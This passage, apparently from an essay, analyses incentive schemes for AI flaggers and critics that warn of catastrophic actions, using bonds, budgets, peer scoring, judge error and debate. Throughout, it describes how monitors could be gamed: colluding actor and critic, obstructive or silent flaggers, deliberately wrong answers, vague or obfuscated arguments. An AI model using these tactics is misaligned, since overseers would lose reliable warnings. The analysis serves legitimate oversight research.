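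One set of 20,000 training questions required the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model trained only to be correct had an error of 0.37, so its confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. The model trained with the quadratic reward had an error of 0.03 and was almost as accurate, with 62.1 percent of answers correct against 63.0 percent. On mathematics problems, for which the models were trained separately, the error was 0.10 with the quadratic reward and 0.26 with the reward for correctness alone.

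On six kinds of question outside the training set, the model with the quadratic reward had an error of 0.21, lower than the 0.46 of the model trained only to be correct and the 0.40 of the original model. These results matter because a flagger's first real catastrophe will usually fall outside its training set. An error of 0.21 is still far too large to support fine distinctions between stakes.

Even an error of 0.03 is thirty times the 0.1 percent threshold for a review. If the ten bands are equally wide, the measure puts a danger of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 20 in the same band. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful warnings. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, a flagger that states 1 in 100,000 every time is perfectly calibrated and of no help. A useful flagger also has to state higher probabilities for catastrophic actions than for safe ones. In Damani and colleagues'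 results, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69 percent of the time. That is better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but not good enough to find 10 catastrophes among a million actions.

More than a third of the model's answers were wrong, so training included many examples of both right and wrong answers. Real catastrophes would provide almost no examples, so an overseer who wants to train a flagger this way would need planted test cases.

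Damani and colleagues also show why their reward could not use the logarithmic score. If an answer has an even chance of being correct, honestly stating 50 percent confidence earns an average of half a point for correctness and loses 0.69 on the score, for a total of −0.19. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with zero confidence, earns zero. The model would therefore do better to answer wrongly on purpose. A flagger that only judges someone else's action can't do this, so the flag rule above avoids the problem. The problem would return if the same model both proposed the actions and staked on them.

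### Bonds for challenging a computation

Fixed stakes are already common in systems that verify computations. One party posts a result along with a deposit, and others have a limited time to challenge the result. If a challenge succeeds, the challenger receives some or all of the deposit. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes such a scheme for work done by AI agents and can optionally require a bond from the challenger too.

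Let G be the prize, F the cost of checking and making the challenge, and B the bond. A challenger who gives the result a probability p of being wrong expects pG − F without a bond. The bond adds an expected loss of (1 − p)B, so a challenge pays when

p > (F + B)/(G + B).

With G = 100 and F = 5, the threshold without a bond is 5 percent. A bond of 20 raises it to 25/120, or about 21 percent. To restore the 5 percent threshold and keep the bond, the overseer would have to raise the prize from 100 to 480. A bond that is small relative to the prize can therefore suppress most low-probability challenges.

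The formula assumes that the challenger risks the bond while still unsure. In many computations, though, a check settles the question, so the challenger can spend 5 on checking and post the bond only after finding an error. It then never expects to lose the bond, and checking is worthwhile once the chance of an error reaches 5 percent, whatever the bond's size. Such a bond deters only people who challenge without checking, which is what an overseer would want.

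Warnings of catastrophe can seldom be checked this way. Suppose the flagger has spent the 5 on checking and now puts the probability of danger at 10 percent. Flagging has an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 18, so the flagger stays silent. Because the checking cost is already spent, flagging is worthwhile only if the probability is above B/(G + B), which is 16.7 percent here. The bond most burdens the honest flagger whose evidence is incomplete.

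Bonds that match the other side's deposit are worse still. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that authors put money behind factual claims and that anyone who disputes a claim risk the same amount, partly to discourage frivolous challenges. The winner's prize comes out of the loser's deposit, so G cannot exceed B, and the threshold cannot fall below 50 percent. If jurors take a fifth of the losing deposit, the threshold rises to about 56 percent before any checking costs. An author can also deter critics by posting more than they can afford to match. The proposal is exploratory and concerns published content, where missing a falsehood rarely does irreversible harm. For catastrophe flags, a matching rule would let whoever proposes an action protect it from challenge by staking heavily on its safety.

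Mistakes by the judge add to the bond's effect. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking that a rented computer ran the agreed neural network. Different chips round numbers differently, so the system accepts results within measured tolerances. The payoffs allow for a judge that misses some real faults, but the formula for a challenger who is right leaves out the deposit they would lose after such a miss, even though the rules penalise whoever loses the dispute. This omission matters when judges are unreliable. With the deposit included and the numbers above, a judge who misses 30 percent of real faults raises the threshold from 21 to about 30 percent. Yao and colleagues can assume tiny error rates because their system compares numbers with a reference calculation, and it raised no dispute against honest work on 1,000 test inputs. Most claims about future harm have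 no comparable reference.

A more recent system, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), shows how often an honest claimant might lose. The company behind an AI agent sets money aside and promises, for example, that the agent will email only people on a certain list. A user who believes the agent broke a promise posts a bond and files a claim. If an automatic check of the agent's recorded actions finds a violation, the user recovers the bond and receives a payout. Otherwise, the company keeps the bond.

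Across three sets of test tasks, the checker detected a violation in 63.6 percent of violating runs and raised a false alarm in 6.7 percent of the others. But in simulated airline and retail customer service, it caught only 16 percent of violating runs by one model and 19 percent by another, mostly because the records did not show what the customer had agreed to. At a 16 percent detection rate, a user with a genuine complaint would lose the bond about five times in six. Claiming would be profitable on average only if the payout were more than five times the bond, unless the user could tell beforehand which violations the checker would detect. Recording more of the agent's dealings with users in a structured form raised detection across all the tests to 79.8 percent, so better evidence can reduce the suppression of genuine complaints without changing the bond.

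In Hua and colleagues' scheme, the user wins if the company fails to produce the records within three days or produces records that do not match the fingerprints taken at the time. This rule would suit catastrophe flags well. Without it, the accused party could defeat a true claim by withholding the evidence and then keep the claimant's bond.

### Who checks when faults are rare

All of these schemes need someone to look for faults. Checking takes effort whether or not it finds anything, so when faults are rare, there may be nobody who checks. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) gives this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, as one reason not to take honest challengers for granted.

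With the earlier prize of 100 and checking cost of 5, checking pays only if more than 5 percent of results are wrong, assuming a check settles the question. If a dishonest party cheats less often than that, nobody checks and cheating is safe, but if it cheats more often, checking becomes profitable and catches it. In the simplest model, with one cheat and one checker, the rate of cheating settles at F/G, or 5 percent. A harsher penalty for the cheat reduces the amount of checking needed to hold cheating at this rate, but doesn't lower the rate itself. To lower it, the overseer has to increase the prize or make checking cheaper.

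Accidents pose a different problem, because they do not become more common when nobody is checking. In the earlier example, 10 actions in 1,000,000 were catastrophic. If each check costs 5, volunteers would examine actions only if the prize for finding a catastrophic one were above 500,000. An overseer can require an AI critic to read every action, but must still give the critic a reason to read carefully.

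One remedy is to pay checkers whether or not they find a fault. Shi and Joo suggest subsidising challengers for tasks where faults seem too rare for anyone else to bother checking. Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits funded by user fees. If audits and challenges together cover 5 percent of results and the judge misses one fault in 1,000, a cheat has a 4.995 percent chance of being punished. Someone who could save 10 by secretly running a cheaper model would then do better to be honest if the penalty is a little over 200, assuming that the judge never punishes honest work.

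That arithmetic works for repeated fraud but not for a single irreversible act. Auditing 5 percent of actions can deter a party that fears the penalty, but it stops only about one accidental catastrophe in twenty. Random audits still help measure how often flaggers miss problems.

### Paying one flagger or several

An overseer might try to solve the problem by inviting many flaggers and rewarding the first to be right. Lee and colleagues examine this design for blockchain systems. In their model, a party posts a deposit with a fraudulent result and forfeits the deposit if a challenge succeeds. Fewer than half of the challengers are secretly working with that party. Their two goals are that an honest challenger should not expect to lose money and that the cheating party and its allies should together lose at least a set share of the deposit.

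Both goals are hard to meet when only one challenger can win. If the cheat sells the right to go first, its ally can outbid everyone, since the payment returns to the same group. The ally then wins the prize, and the honest challengers get nothing for the checks they paid for. If an outsider sells the right instead, challengers bid away nearly all the gain from winning, so even the winner does not recover the cost of checking. If the system picks the winner at random, each of N challengers has a 1/N chance of the prize, so the prize must cover N initial checks plus the cost of carrying one challenge through. If a check costs 5 and carrying the challenge through costs 1, a prize of 100 supports at most 19 challengers.

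The alternative is to reward everyone who submits a valid challenge, in equal shares. Nobody then gains by buying an earlier place. It remains possible for the cheat's allies to submit challenges too and recover part of the deposit, so Lee and colleagues would destroy some of it instead of paying it all out. Let c be the full cost of a challenge, A the number of allies and η the smallest share of the deposit that the cheating group must lose. When allies make up more than 1 − η of the challengers, the condition is

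deposit ≥ cA/(1 − η).

Suppose that a challenge costs 6, that 30 of 100 challengers are allies of the cheat, and that the cheat and its allies together must lose 80 percent of the deposit. The deposit must then be at least 900. At 900, the system pays two-thirds to the challengers and destroys the rest. Each challenger receives 6, just enough to cover its costs, and the allies recover 180, or 20 percent of the deposit.

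Lee and colleagues stress that the number of honest challengers does not appear in this condition, but the condition holds only while allies exceed the stated share, here 20 percent. With more than 150 challengers, the 30 allies fall below that share, and the deposit has to grow by 6 for each additional challenger. The single-winner design with a random draw has a similar limit. On the same figures, it needs a deposit of about 752 for 100 challengers, compared with 900 when all of them are paid, because only one has to complete the challenge. The main advantage of paying several is protection against anyone who can buy or control the order of challenges.

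The result is therefore less discouraging for AI oversight than for blockchains, because an overseer can run the queue itself and has no reason to sell places in it. Collusion is a more serious concern. If an acting model and its critic care about their combined reward, taking 100 from one and giving it to the other leaves them no worse off. Except in a zero-sum debate, the overseer can prevent this by making the actor lose more than the critic gains, which has the same effect as destroying part of the deposit.

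The model of Lee and colleagues also leaves out false challenges. It considers only fraudulent results and assumes that the system always recognises the fraud once someone honest objects. If judges can err, equal shares may encourage flaggers to copy one another. A critic that sees three others flag an action can join them without doing any work, and its flag then looks like independent evidence. Lee and colleagues mention paying more for earlier challenges to discourage this free-riding, but note that it would favour a cheat who has prepared an ally's challenge in advance. Keeping flags secret until all the critics have reported would be simpler where the overseer controls the process.

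### Scoring flaggers against each other

With several flaggers, the overseer may be able to reward honesty without knowing the truth. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) score each AI agent's report against the other agents' reports. Their simplest example needs only new labels to apply to catastrophe flags.

Two critics examine an action that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, neither sees a problem. If it is dangerous, exactly one of them, chosen at random, sees the danger. A critic that sees nothing should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that the other sees nothing either, while a critic that sees the danger knows that the other does not. The overseer wants the action to go ahead only if it is safe, but both critics would rather it went ahead regardless.

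Each critic reports what it saw. From that report, the overseer works out what the critic should believe about the other critic, then uses a quadratic rule to score that belief against the other's report. A critic that saw nothing expects a score of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a danger. A critic that saw the danger expects 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. A critic that is alone in seeing the danger earns the highest score by reporting it, whereas under a rule that simply rewarded agreement, it would learn to keep quiet.

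Two further adjustments to the agents' rewards complete the scheme. One cancels out any gain the critic would get from the action itself, and the other imposes an infinite penalty on any agent that departs from the plan. Bergemann and colleagues justify this by treating rewards to AI agents as free and unbounded, since raising a number in a training program need not cost money. They show that large enough rewards let a designer bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as agents with different private information also hold different beliefs about one another.

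That assumption is much harder to meet when dangers are rare. Two critics that almost always see nothing have almost the same beliefs whether or not one of them has spotted a problem. If the chance of danger in the example falls from one in two to one in 1,000, the advantage of honesty shrinks from 2/9 to about 1/2,000,000. If lying still brought a benefit of 1 that the scheme had failed to cancel, the overseer would have to multiply the scores by about 2 million to outweigh it. Many training methods clip rewards or rescale them within each batch, so multiplying the scores by that much may not have the intended effect.

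Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. If one critic never reports a danger, the other earns 1 by always reporting one and only 7/9 by reporting nothing, whatever it sees. If that critic always warns, the silent one does best to stay silent. Neither gains by changing its strategy, but their reports contain no information and the overseer blocks everything. The critic that always warns earns more than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out such outcomes to future work.

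Their scheme requires the designer to know what each kind of agent believes about the others. They contrast it with an experiment by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who used a separate expert model to predict one model's answer from another's. By their account, rewarding models on that basis recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive training had removed. This is encouraging evidence that peer scoring can improve truthfulness, though the experiment did not test warnings of rare disasters.

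### When the flagger has little to lose

A stake can deter a flagger only up to the amount W that the flagger is able to lose. To keep the flagging threshold at t, the overseer must cap the reward for an upheld flag at W(1 − t)/t. The cap is 999W for a review with a threshold of 0.1 percent and 10W for a veto with a threshold of 1/11. A flagger with little to lose can therefore be a good source of warnings if its flags can trigger only a review and the reward is its only incentive to flag.

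The flagger becomes dangerous when it values obstruction at more than W. The earlier remedy, scaling up both payments, is not possible if the flagger has nothing more to lose.

During training, the overseer can give the flagger a reward that it loses if its flag is rejected. Rewards of 1 for silence, 0 for a rejected flag and 1 + R for an upheld flag create the same incentives as rewards of 0, −1 and R. This also helps with a debater that is about to lose, but its stake has to come from a separate reward that the debate's result can't take away, so that a rejected flag still lowers its total reward.

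After training, a model that no longer receives rewards has nothing at stake in the ordinary sense, so how carefully it flags depends on the habits training has left. The overseer could require the company that runs the flagger to post the bond, much as Hua and colleagues have companies set aside money to back their agents' promises. A company that loses money on every rejected flag would have reason to improve its flagger, but the quickest way to stop the losses would be to make it flag less.

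For human flaggers, a bond deters people with less money as well as people with less confidence in their claim. A sum that is trivial for a large firm may keep a junior engineer from reporting something only she has seen. The overseer can avoid this by waiving the bond for individuals, provided it has another way to limit abuse, such as a cap on the number of flags.

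## Limits on the number of false flags

Under a budget rule, the overseer allows each flagger a fixed number of rejected flags. Flags that the judge upholds don't count against this allowance, and a flagger that uses it up can no longer flag. The rule caps the number of false flags at the allowance, even for a flagger that cares only about obstruction and can ignore penalties because it has nothing to lose. However, a flagger that has run out cannot raise a true warning either.

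### How a budget moves the flagging threshold

Suppose a flagger is allowed one rejected flag, earns 1 for each upheld flag and faces no other penalty. In each case, it learns the probability of catastrophe, p, before deciding whether to flag, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

With one case left, the allowance has no later use, so the flagger flags at any probability above zero and expects to earn 1/2. With two cases left, staying silent keeps that expected 1/2. Flagging earns 1 and keeps the 1/2 if the judge agrees, but yields nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1.5p. The flagger therefore flags only if p is above 1/3.

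With two cases left, it expects to earn 5/6. A third of the time it stays silent and keeps the 1/2 it expects from the last case. Otherwise it flags, at an average probability of 2/3, which is worth 1. With three cases left, staying silent is worth 5/6 and flagging is worth (1 + 5/6)p, so it flags only when p is above 5/11, or about 45 percent.

In general, if the later cases are worth v to a flagger that still has its allowance, the threshold is v/(1 + v). This is the earlier formula L/(R + L) with R = 1 and the penalty L equal to v, the value of the lost future opportunities. The threshold is about 69 percent with ten cases left and 90 percent with 100.

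A scarce allowance thus makes the flagger hold back early and flag freely at the end, however large the danger. The overseer in the earlier example always wants to review any case with more than a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, but with three cases left this flagger stays silent even at 45 percent. Over 100 cases, flagging everything would catch 50 catastrophes on average, while a flagger with this allowance catches about nine.

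A limit on false flags is a bigger problem when catastrophes are rare. In the earlier base-rate example, the flagger raised 9 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. If they come in random order and the flagger cannot tell which are stronger, it will raise an average of only 0.09 true flags before it uses up an allowance of 100 rejections. An acting model could also use up the allowance on purpose by taking harmless actions that look dangerous.

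### How players use a limited number of challenges

Professional sport already uses this rule, and there is data on how it works. In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a ball or a strike. Since 2026, Major League Baseball has let the batter, catcher or pitcher challenge that call immediately, and an automated tracking system decides whether it was right. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

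Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 a game, and the system overturned 54 percent of the challenged calls, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The timing of the challenges resembles the example. The first three of the nine innings averaged 1,005 challenges each, and 61 percent succeeded. The ninth had 1,366, and 40 percent succeeded. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which has figures to mid-June, teams with two challenges left in the ninth won 36.3 percent of their challenges, and teams with one left won 45.7 percent. In the fifth to seventh innings, the number of challenges left made little consistent difference.

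*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether baseball teams challenge too rarely by comparing the runs a team expects to gain from a correction, G, with the value of the later corrections it would forgo by losing a challenge, L. A challenge is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds L/(G + L). For a home batter at the start of a game who would gain a tenth of a run, the threshold is about 47 percent with two challenges left and 61 percent with one.

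The size of the gain matters even more. In one first-inning call, a correction was worth 0.782 runs, so a 10.3 percent chance of success justified a challenge. In another, a correction was worth 0.032 runs, and the threshold was 72.6 percent. The first player let the call stand, and the second challenged and won. A flagger rewarded in proportion to the harm it prevents would have reason to save its allowance for the gravest dangers. The flagger in the example has no such reason, because it receives the same reward for every upheld flag.

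In 983 games from the second half of the season, teams made 4.59 challenges a game. The policy that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues recommend would make 6.14 and recover 18.5 percent more run value, although 43.8 percent of challenges would succeed instead of 54.7 percent. This estimate depends on a model of how well players see the pitch and on the assumption that the recorded sequence of pitches would stay the same. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, also find that players left many wrong calls unchallenged. They note that when a player doesn't challenge a wrong call, observers can't tell whether the player missed the error or was saving the challenge. An overseer would have the same difficulty interpreting a flagger's silence when the number of flags is limited.

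Tennis players come closer to the ideal. Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (*On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, 2012) studied 2,008 challenges from men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. Most tournaments allowed two failed challenges per set, plus one more if the set reached a tiebreak, the deciding game. Overall, 38 percent of challenges succeeded. The rate fell from 40.5 percent early in a set to 34.9 percent late in a set and 26.5 percent in tiebreaks. Players were choosier about challenging when more of the set remained, even after the researchers adjusted for the importance of each point, which tends to be greater late in a set.

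The tennis players challenged too rarely, but they still gained 97 percent of the improvement in their chances of winning that the best strategy would have given them. In the model by Pipping-Gamón and colleagues, baseball teams gained about 84 percent of what the recommended policy would have given them. The two figures measure different things. The tennis data also include only calls that players challenged, so Abramitzky and colleagues had to assume how often players felt more or less sure.

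One suggested reason for players' caution in challenging calls is embarrassment, because commentators criticise failed challenges and treat a high success rate as a sign of skill. Players also differ widely in how often they challenge. One top-ten tennis player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments and another made 52, according to the University of Sussex (2008). The baseball player Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times in 2026 without challenging once. The same limit on false flags can therefore stop some flaggers from flagging at all while hardly restraining others.

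A budget suits sport for three reasons that don't apply to catastrophe flags: more than a third of the tennis challenges and more than half of the baseball ones succeeded, a machine settles each challenge within seconds, and a missed correction usually loses a point or a fraction of a run.

### Quotas over many decisions

A stronger reason to ration claims, from economic theory, is that a quota can make people honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show that problems of private information become negligible when an organiser links many independent copies of the same decision.

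In their simplest example, two people choose between two options, and each may care a little or a lot. With only one decision, both will claim to care a lot. With two, the organiser can let each person make that claim only once, so each does best to use it on the decision that matters more to them. With many decisions, each person must give every possible answer as often as its known frequency predicts, and no more often.

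The quota sometimes forces a false answer, because a person's true preferences won't match the predicted frequencies exactly. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of such answers shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions cut it to about a tenth. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel loosened one bound in the argument, but the theorem still holds (*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, 2022).

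Applying the rule to flags would require a flagger to flag exactly as many actions as the overseer expects to be catastrophic. Suppose the overseer expects 10 in 1,000,000, and that catastrophic actions occur independently. The actual number will exceed ten about 42 percent of the time, and on average 1.25 catastrophic actions will fall outside the quota. Even a flagger that recognised every catastrophic action would therefore have to leave about one in eight unflagged. If half the actions were catastrophic, the excess would average about 200 out of 500,000, or 0.04 percent. A large number of actions therefore doesn't prevent a large proportional excess when very few of them are expected to be catastrophic.

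The theorem's other conditions also fit poorly. Nobody knows the true frequency of catastrophes, and they are not independent, because a single fault in a model can produce several at once. The theorem also concerns average results over many decisions, and a good average does little to help if one false answer allows irreversible harm. It also assumes that each person's private information is about their own preferences. When the information affects everyone, as it does with a hidden danger, Jackson and Sonnenschein note that a nearly truthful outcome still exists, but some settings may have other stable outcomes far from the truth.

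Quotas work better for sorting flags than for suppressing them. A critic that raises 1,000 flags a month could be allowed to mark only 50 as urgent. It would have to choose its most serious warnings, and the other 950 would stay in the queue.

### Records of past accuracy

A record of past accuracy works as a softer budget. The flagger can raise any number of flags, but how soon someone reads them depends on that record.

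A critic's record should count harm prevented minus reviews used. Judging critics by the share of their flags upheld rewards them for flagging too rarely. In baseball the better policy had the lower success rate, and Abramitzky and colleagues warn that a tennis player with a high success rate may be challenging too little. Suppose one critic raises a single flag, which proves true, while another raises 1,000, of which five prove true. If preventing a catastrophe is worth 1,000 reviews, the first critic's net benefit is 999 reviews and the second's is 4,000, even though only 0.5 percent of the second critic's flags were true.

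Records of rare events also take a long time to become informative. A critic whose flags are true one time in 100 has a 37 percent chance of having its first 100 flags all rejected, and a critic whose flags are true one time in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance. The second critic is ten times worse but only about two and a half times as likely to produce 100 straight rejections. The overseer could get a usable record sooner by planting dangerous actions, provided the critic can't recognise them.

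Putting a flag far back in the queue is harmless only if the flagged action is on hold until someone reviews it. If the action goes ahead after an hour and nobody reads the flag for a day, a poor record has the same effect as a ban on flagging. The overseer should consider both the action's deadline and the flagger's record when ordering the queue. A flagger could also abuse a good record by building it on easy cases and then using it to obstruct something important.

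### When one model is many flaggers

Many copies of an AI model can run at once, so the overseer has to decide whether each copy gets its own allowance. To show how much this decision matters, the table divides the 100 cases from the earlier example in three ways, with one permitted rejection per allowance.

| Who has an allowance | Threshold at the start | Most false flags possible | Catastrophes caught, out of 50 expected |
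|---|---|---|---|
| All copies share one | 90 percent | 1 | 9 |
| Each of 10 copies, with 10 cases apiece | 69 percent | 10 | 24 |
| Each of 100 copies, with one case apiece | 0 percent | 100 | 50 |

If each copy of a model has its own allowance of false flags, whoever runs the model can get around the limit by starting more copies. If the copies share an allowance, one copy's mistakes can leave the rest unable to flag anything. Baseball teams have the same problem because their players share two ball-strike challenges. In 2026, catchers succeeded 59 percent of the time, batters 49 percent and pitchers 40 percent. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* notes that teams dislike batters challenging out of frustration. Unlike teammates, who make different mistakes, copies of a model are likely to misread the same harmless pattern in the same way, and could exhaust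 a shared allowance within minutes.

Jackson and Sonnenschein include a check against groups that coordinate their answers. If a group's combined answers depart too far from what independent people would give, the mechanism replaces them with random ones. This check could erase a true warning if it were applied to copies of an AI, because honest copies that see the same danger will also agree.

A better approach is to give the allowance to the company or team that controls the copies, scale it to the number of actions they examine, and count repeated flags about the same pattern as one rejection. Starting more copies then doesn't by itself increase the allowance, and a mistake shared by many copies uses up only one unit of it.

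### Exempting the gravest flags

If an overseer exempted the most serious warnings from the cap, a flagger could still report a mass-casualty event after using up its allowance on false warnings about smaller dangers. But a flagger with no allowance left would also have a strong incentive to describe an ordinary danger as a grave one. The same problem arises in the single decision that Jackson and Sonnenschein discuss, where everyone claims to care a lot about the outcome.

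Penalising every rejected grave flag would be a poor remedy, because grave dangers are worth reporting even when they are very unlikely. The overseer can instead apply a separate penalty for exaggerating severity. A judge can often decide whether an action could kill anyone without deciding how likely that is. A flagger would be penalised for warning of mass deaths from an action that could at worst delete a file, but not for reporting a real but remote danger.

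Reviews outside the cap can be useful even if most find nothing. In baseball's separate video reviews of other calls, teams won 50.2 percent of their 1,261 challenges in one season, according to the Associated Press' *Half of MLB video review challenges led to overturned calls*. Umpires started another 173 reviews, which corrected 35 calls (20.2 percent). But umpires have no reason to exaggerate, so we can't infer from these figures how an exemption would work for a flagger that does.

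Both sports also restore some of the allowance when the contest is close. A baseball team that enters an extra inning with no challenges receives one, and the tennis players in the study received an extra challenge for a tiebreak. An overseer could likewise restore one flag before any action it already considers high-risk. Because the overseer would decide when the exception applies, the flagger couldn't gain an extra flag by exaggerating. However, a flagger with no flags left still couldn't report a danger in an action that looked routine.

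## How a flag is judged true or false

Penalties, stakes, bonds and limits apply to flags that the judge rejects, whether or not those flags are false. The judge's mistakes therefore change the flagging threshold, and the change is largest for the dangers the judge is worst at recognising.

### What judge error does to the threshold

Let s be the share of true flags that the judge upholds and f the share of false ones. If the flagger gives the danger a probability p, the chance that the judge upholds its flag is ps + (1 − p)f. Flagging pays when this chance exceeds L/(R + L), the threshold for a judge who never errs. As long as s is greater than f, that means

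p > (L/(R + L) − f)/(s − f).

Suppose L/(R + L) is 0.1 and the judge upholds 2 percent of false flags.

| Share of true flags the judge upholds (s) | Flagging threshold |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 17 percent |
| 10 percent | 100 percent |

In the last row, a flagger that is certain of the danger still only breaks even by reporting it, so it has no reason to do so. A flagger can learn which dangers the judge recognises and stop reporting the others, which are probably the subtle ones that the overseer most needed a critic to catch.

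With a penalty of one-ninth of the reward, flagging everything earns a net reward on average if f, the share of false flags the judge upholds, exceeds 10 percent. With the light penalty suited to reviews, 1/999 of the reward, this happens once f exceeds 0.1 percent. If the judge upholds 2 percent of false flags and 90 percent of true ones, the overseer must raise that penalty about 21-fold, to 2.1 percent of the reward, to keep the threshold for flagging at a 0.1 percent probability of catastrophe. The threshold is then very sensitive to f. If f is really 1 percent, the threshold rises to 1.2 percent, and if f is 3 percent, flagging everything earns a net reward again. An error in s, the share of true flags upheld, matters less, since a fall from 90 to 50 percent raises the threshold only to 0.18 percent.

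Judge error also affects who collects the rewards. In the earlier base-rate example, with 9 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, this judge would uphold about 8 true flags and 200 false ones. It would judge 98 percent of all flags correctly, but 96 percent of the rewards would be for false flags.

Letting the flagger choose its stake doesn't avoid the problem. If the judge recognises only 10 percent of dangers of a certain kind, a flagger that is certain it has found one will stake only 10 percent under the quadratic rule. The overseer can recover the probability the flagger actually assigns to the danger by subtracting f from the stake and dividing by s − f, but only if it knows s and f for that kind of danger.

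Neither rate is fixed, because the flagger can choose what to ask. In a 2025 post, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers a human judge who is wrong about a small share of questions, when no one knows which ones. Trained debaters might steer the debate towards those questions. A judge who errs on 1 percent of ordinary questions could then be wrong about most of the questions they have to judge.

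The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the judge's answers on a small share of questions. The claim survives only if it holds despite that many errors. Applied to a claim that an action is safe, this rule would expose some dangers that the judge can't see, but it would also defeat some sound arguments for safety. UK AISI's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A commenter asks how anyone could set the permitted share when many questions have no known answer. One reply is that larger teams of experts could check some answers. Another is to raise the share until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which bases the share on what the overseer can tolerate rather than on how often the judge errs.

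### Why the truth often stays unknown

Ordinary operation reveals little about s and f, because the overseer never sees whether a blocked action would have done harm. If the judge keeps upholding flags against a type of action that is harmless, each block removes the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. The overseer does learn that rejecting a flag was a mistake if disaster follows, but too late to prevent it.

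Letting flagged actions go ahead would supply the missing evidence, but at an unacceptable risk. If a flagger estimates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, an accurate estimate means that nothing happens 49 times in 50, so one uneventful outcome is only weak evidence against it. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that such warnings are exaggerated, the overseer would need to see about 149 flagged actions in a row pass without incident. If the warnings were accurate, that many actions would cause three catastrophes on average.

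The overseer therefore has to settle most flags on the arguments alone.

### Refuted and not proven

A judge may reject a flag because the evidence shows the action is harmless, or because the flagger has failed to make its case. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this difference in a method that ranks AI models by having them find errors in one another's answers. A verifier can mark an alleged error as upheld, rejected or unresolved, and unresolved cases don't count towards the ranking.

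Punishing only refuted flags would protect an honest flagger whose evidence is incomplete. With R = 9 and L = 1, if the judge who upholds 10 percent of true flags and 2 percent of false ones penalizes every rejection, even a true flag gains nothing on average, so no flag is worth raising. If the judge can refute half of the false flags and none of the true ones, and penalizes only refuted flags, a true flag gains 0.9 on average and a false one loses 0.32. The probability of being true above which a flag is worth raising then falls from 100 to 26 percent.

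This rule is weak because many false flags are hard to refute. If the judge can refute only a tenth of them, the flagger gains 0.08 on average from each false flag and so benefits from flagging everything. The flagger can also make refutation harder by being vague, for example by warning that an action "could compromise the system" without saying how.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this tactic in debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. One debater argued that a melting iceberg's displacement would increase, so water would spill over the side of the tub. He could mean the ice alone when defending the increase, and the ice together with the air trapped in it when defending the spill. *Writeup* proposes cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent questions a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and doesn't know how the argument has developed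 since. An overseer could ask a saved copy of the flagger which system would fail and how, and treat contradictory answers as a refutation.

Unresolved flags must also carry some penalty. Barnes and colleagues list forcing a draw, through delay or confusion, among the strategies open to a dishonest debater. A flagger that wants to obstruct can do the same if the action has to wait while its flag is unresolved. A small fee on every flag, like the one Takáts proposes for bank reports, deals with much of this problem. When the judge can refute only a tenth of false flags, a fee of 0.1 turns the false flag's gain of 0.08 into a loss of 0.02, while a true flag still earns 0.8. The threshold for flagging is then a 2.4 percent chance that the flag is true.

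The full penalty should apply only to refuted flags, provided that every flag carries a small fee and contains a claim specific enough to refute. A verdict of "not proven" should determine what the flagger pays but not whether the action goes ahead.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a specific claim can be impossible to refute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes people debating physics problems. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. In this situation, called the obfuscated arguments problem, the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

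The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below a certain value X and none above X, and therefore none at all. At least one of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

A judge might see through this example, because factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano found no such clue in the physics arguments, and they believe a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. When Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, she was fairly sure the water would travel equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the flaw in the opposing argument,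 which relied on a standard principle about pressure in moving fluids.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic. Someone defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false. Doing the same to each of them produces four statements, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

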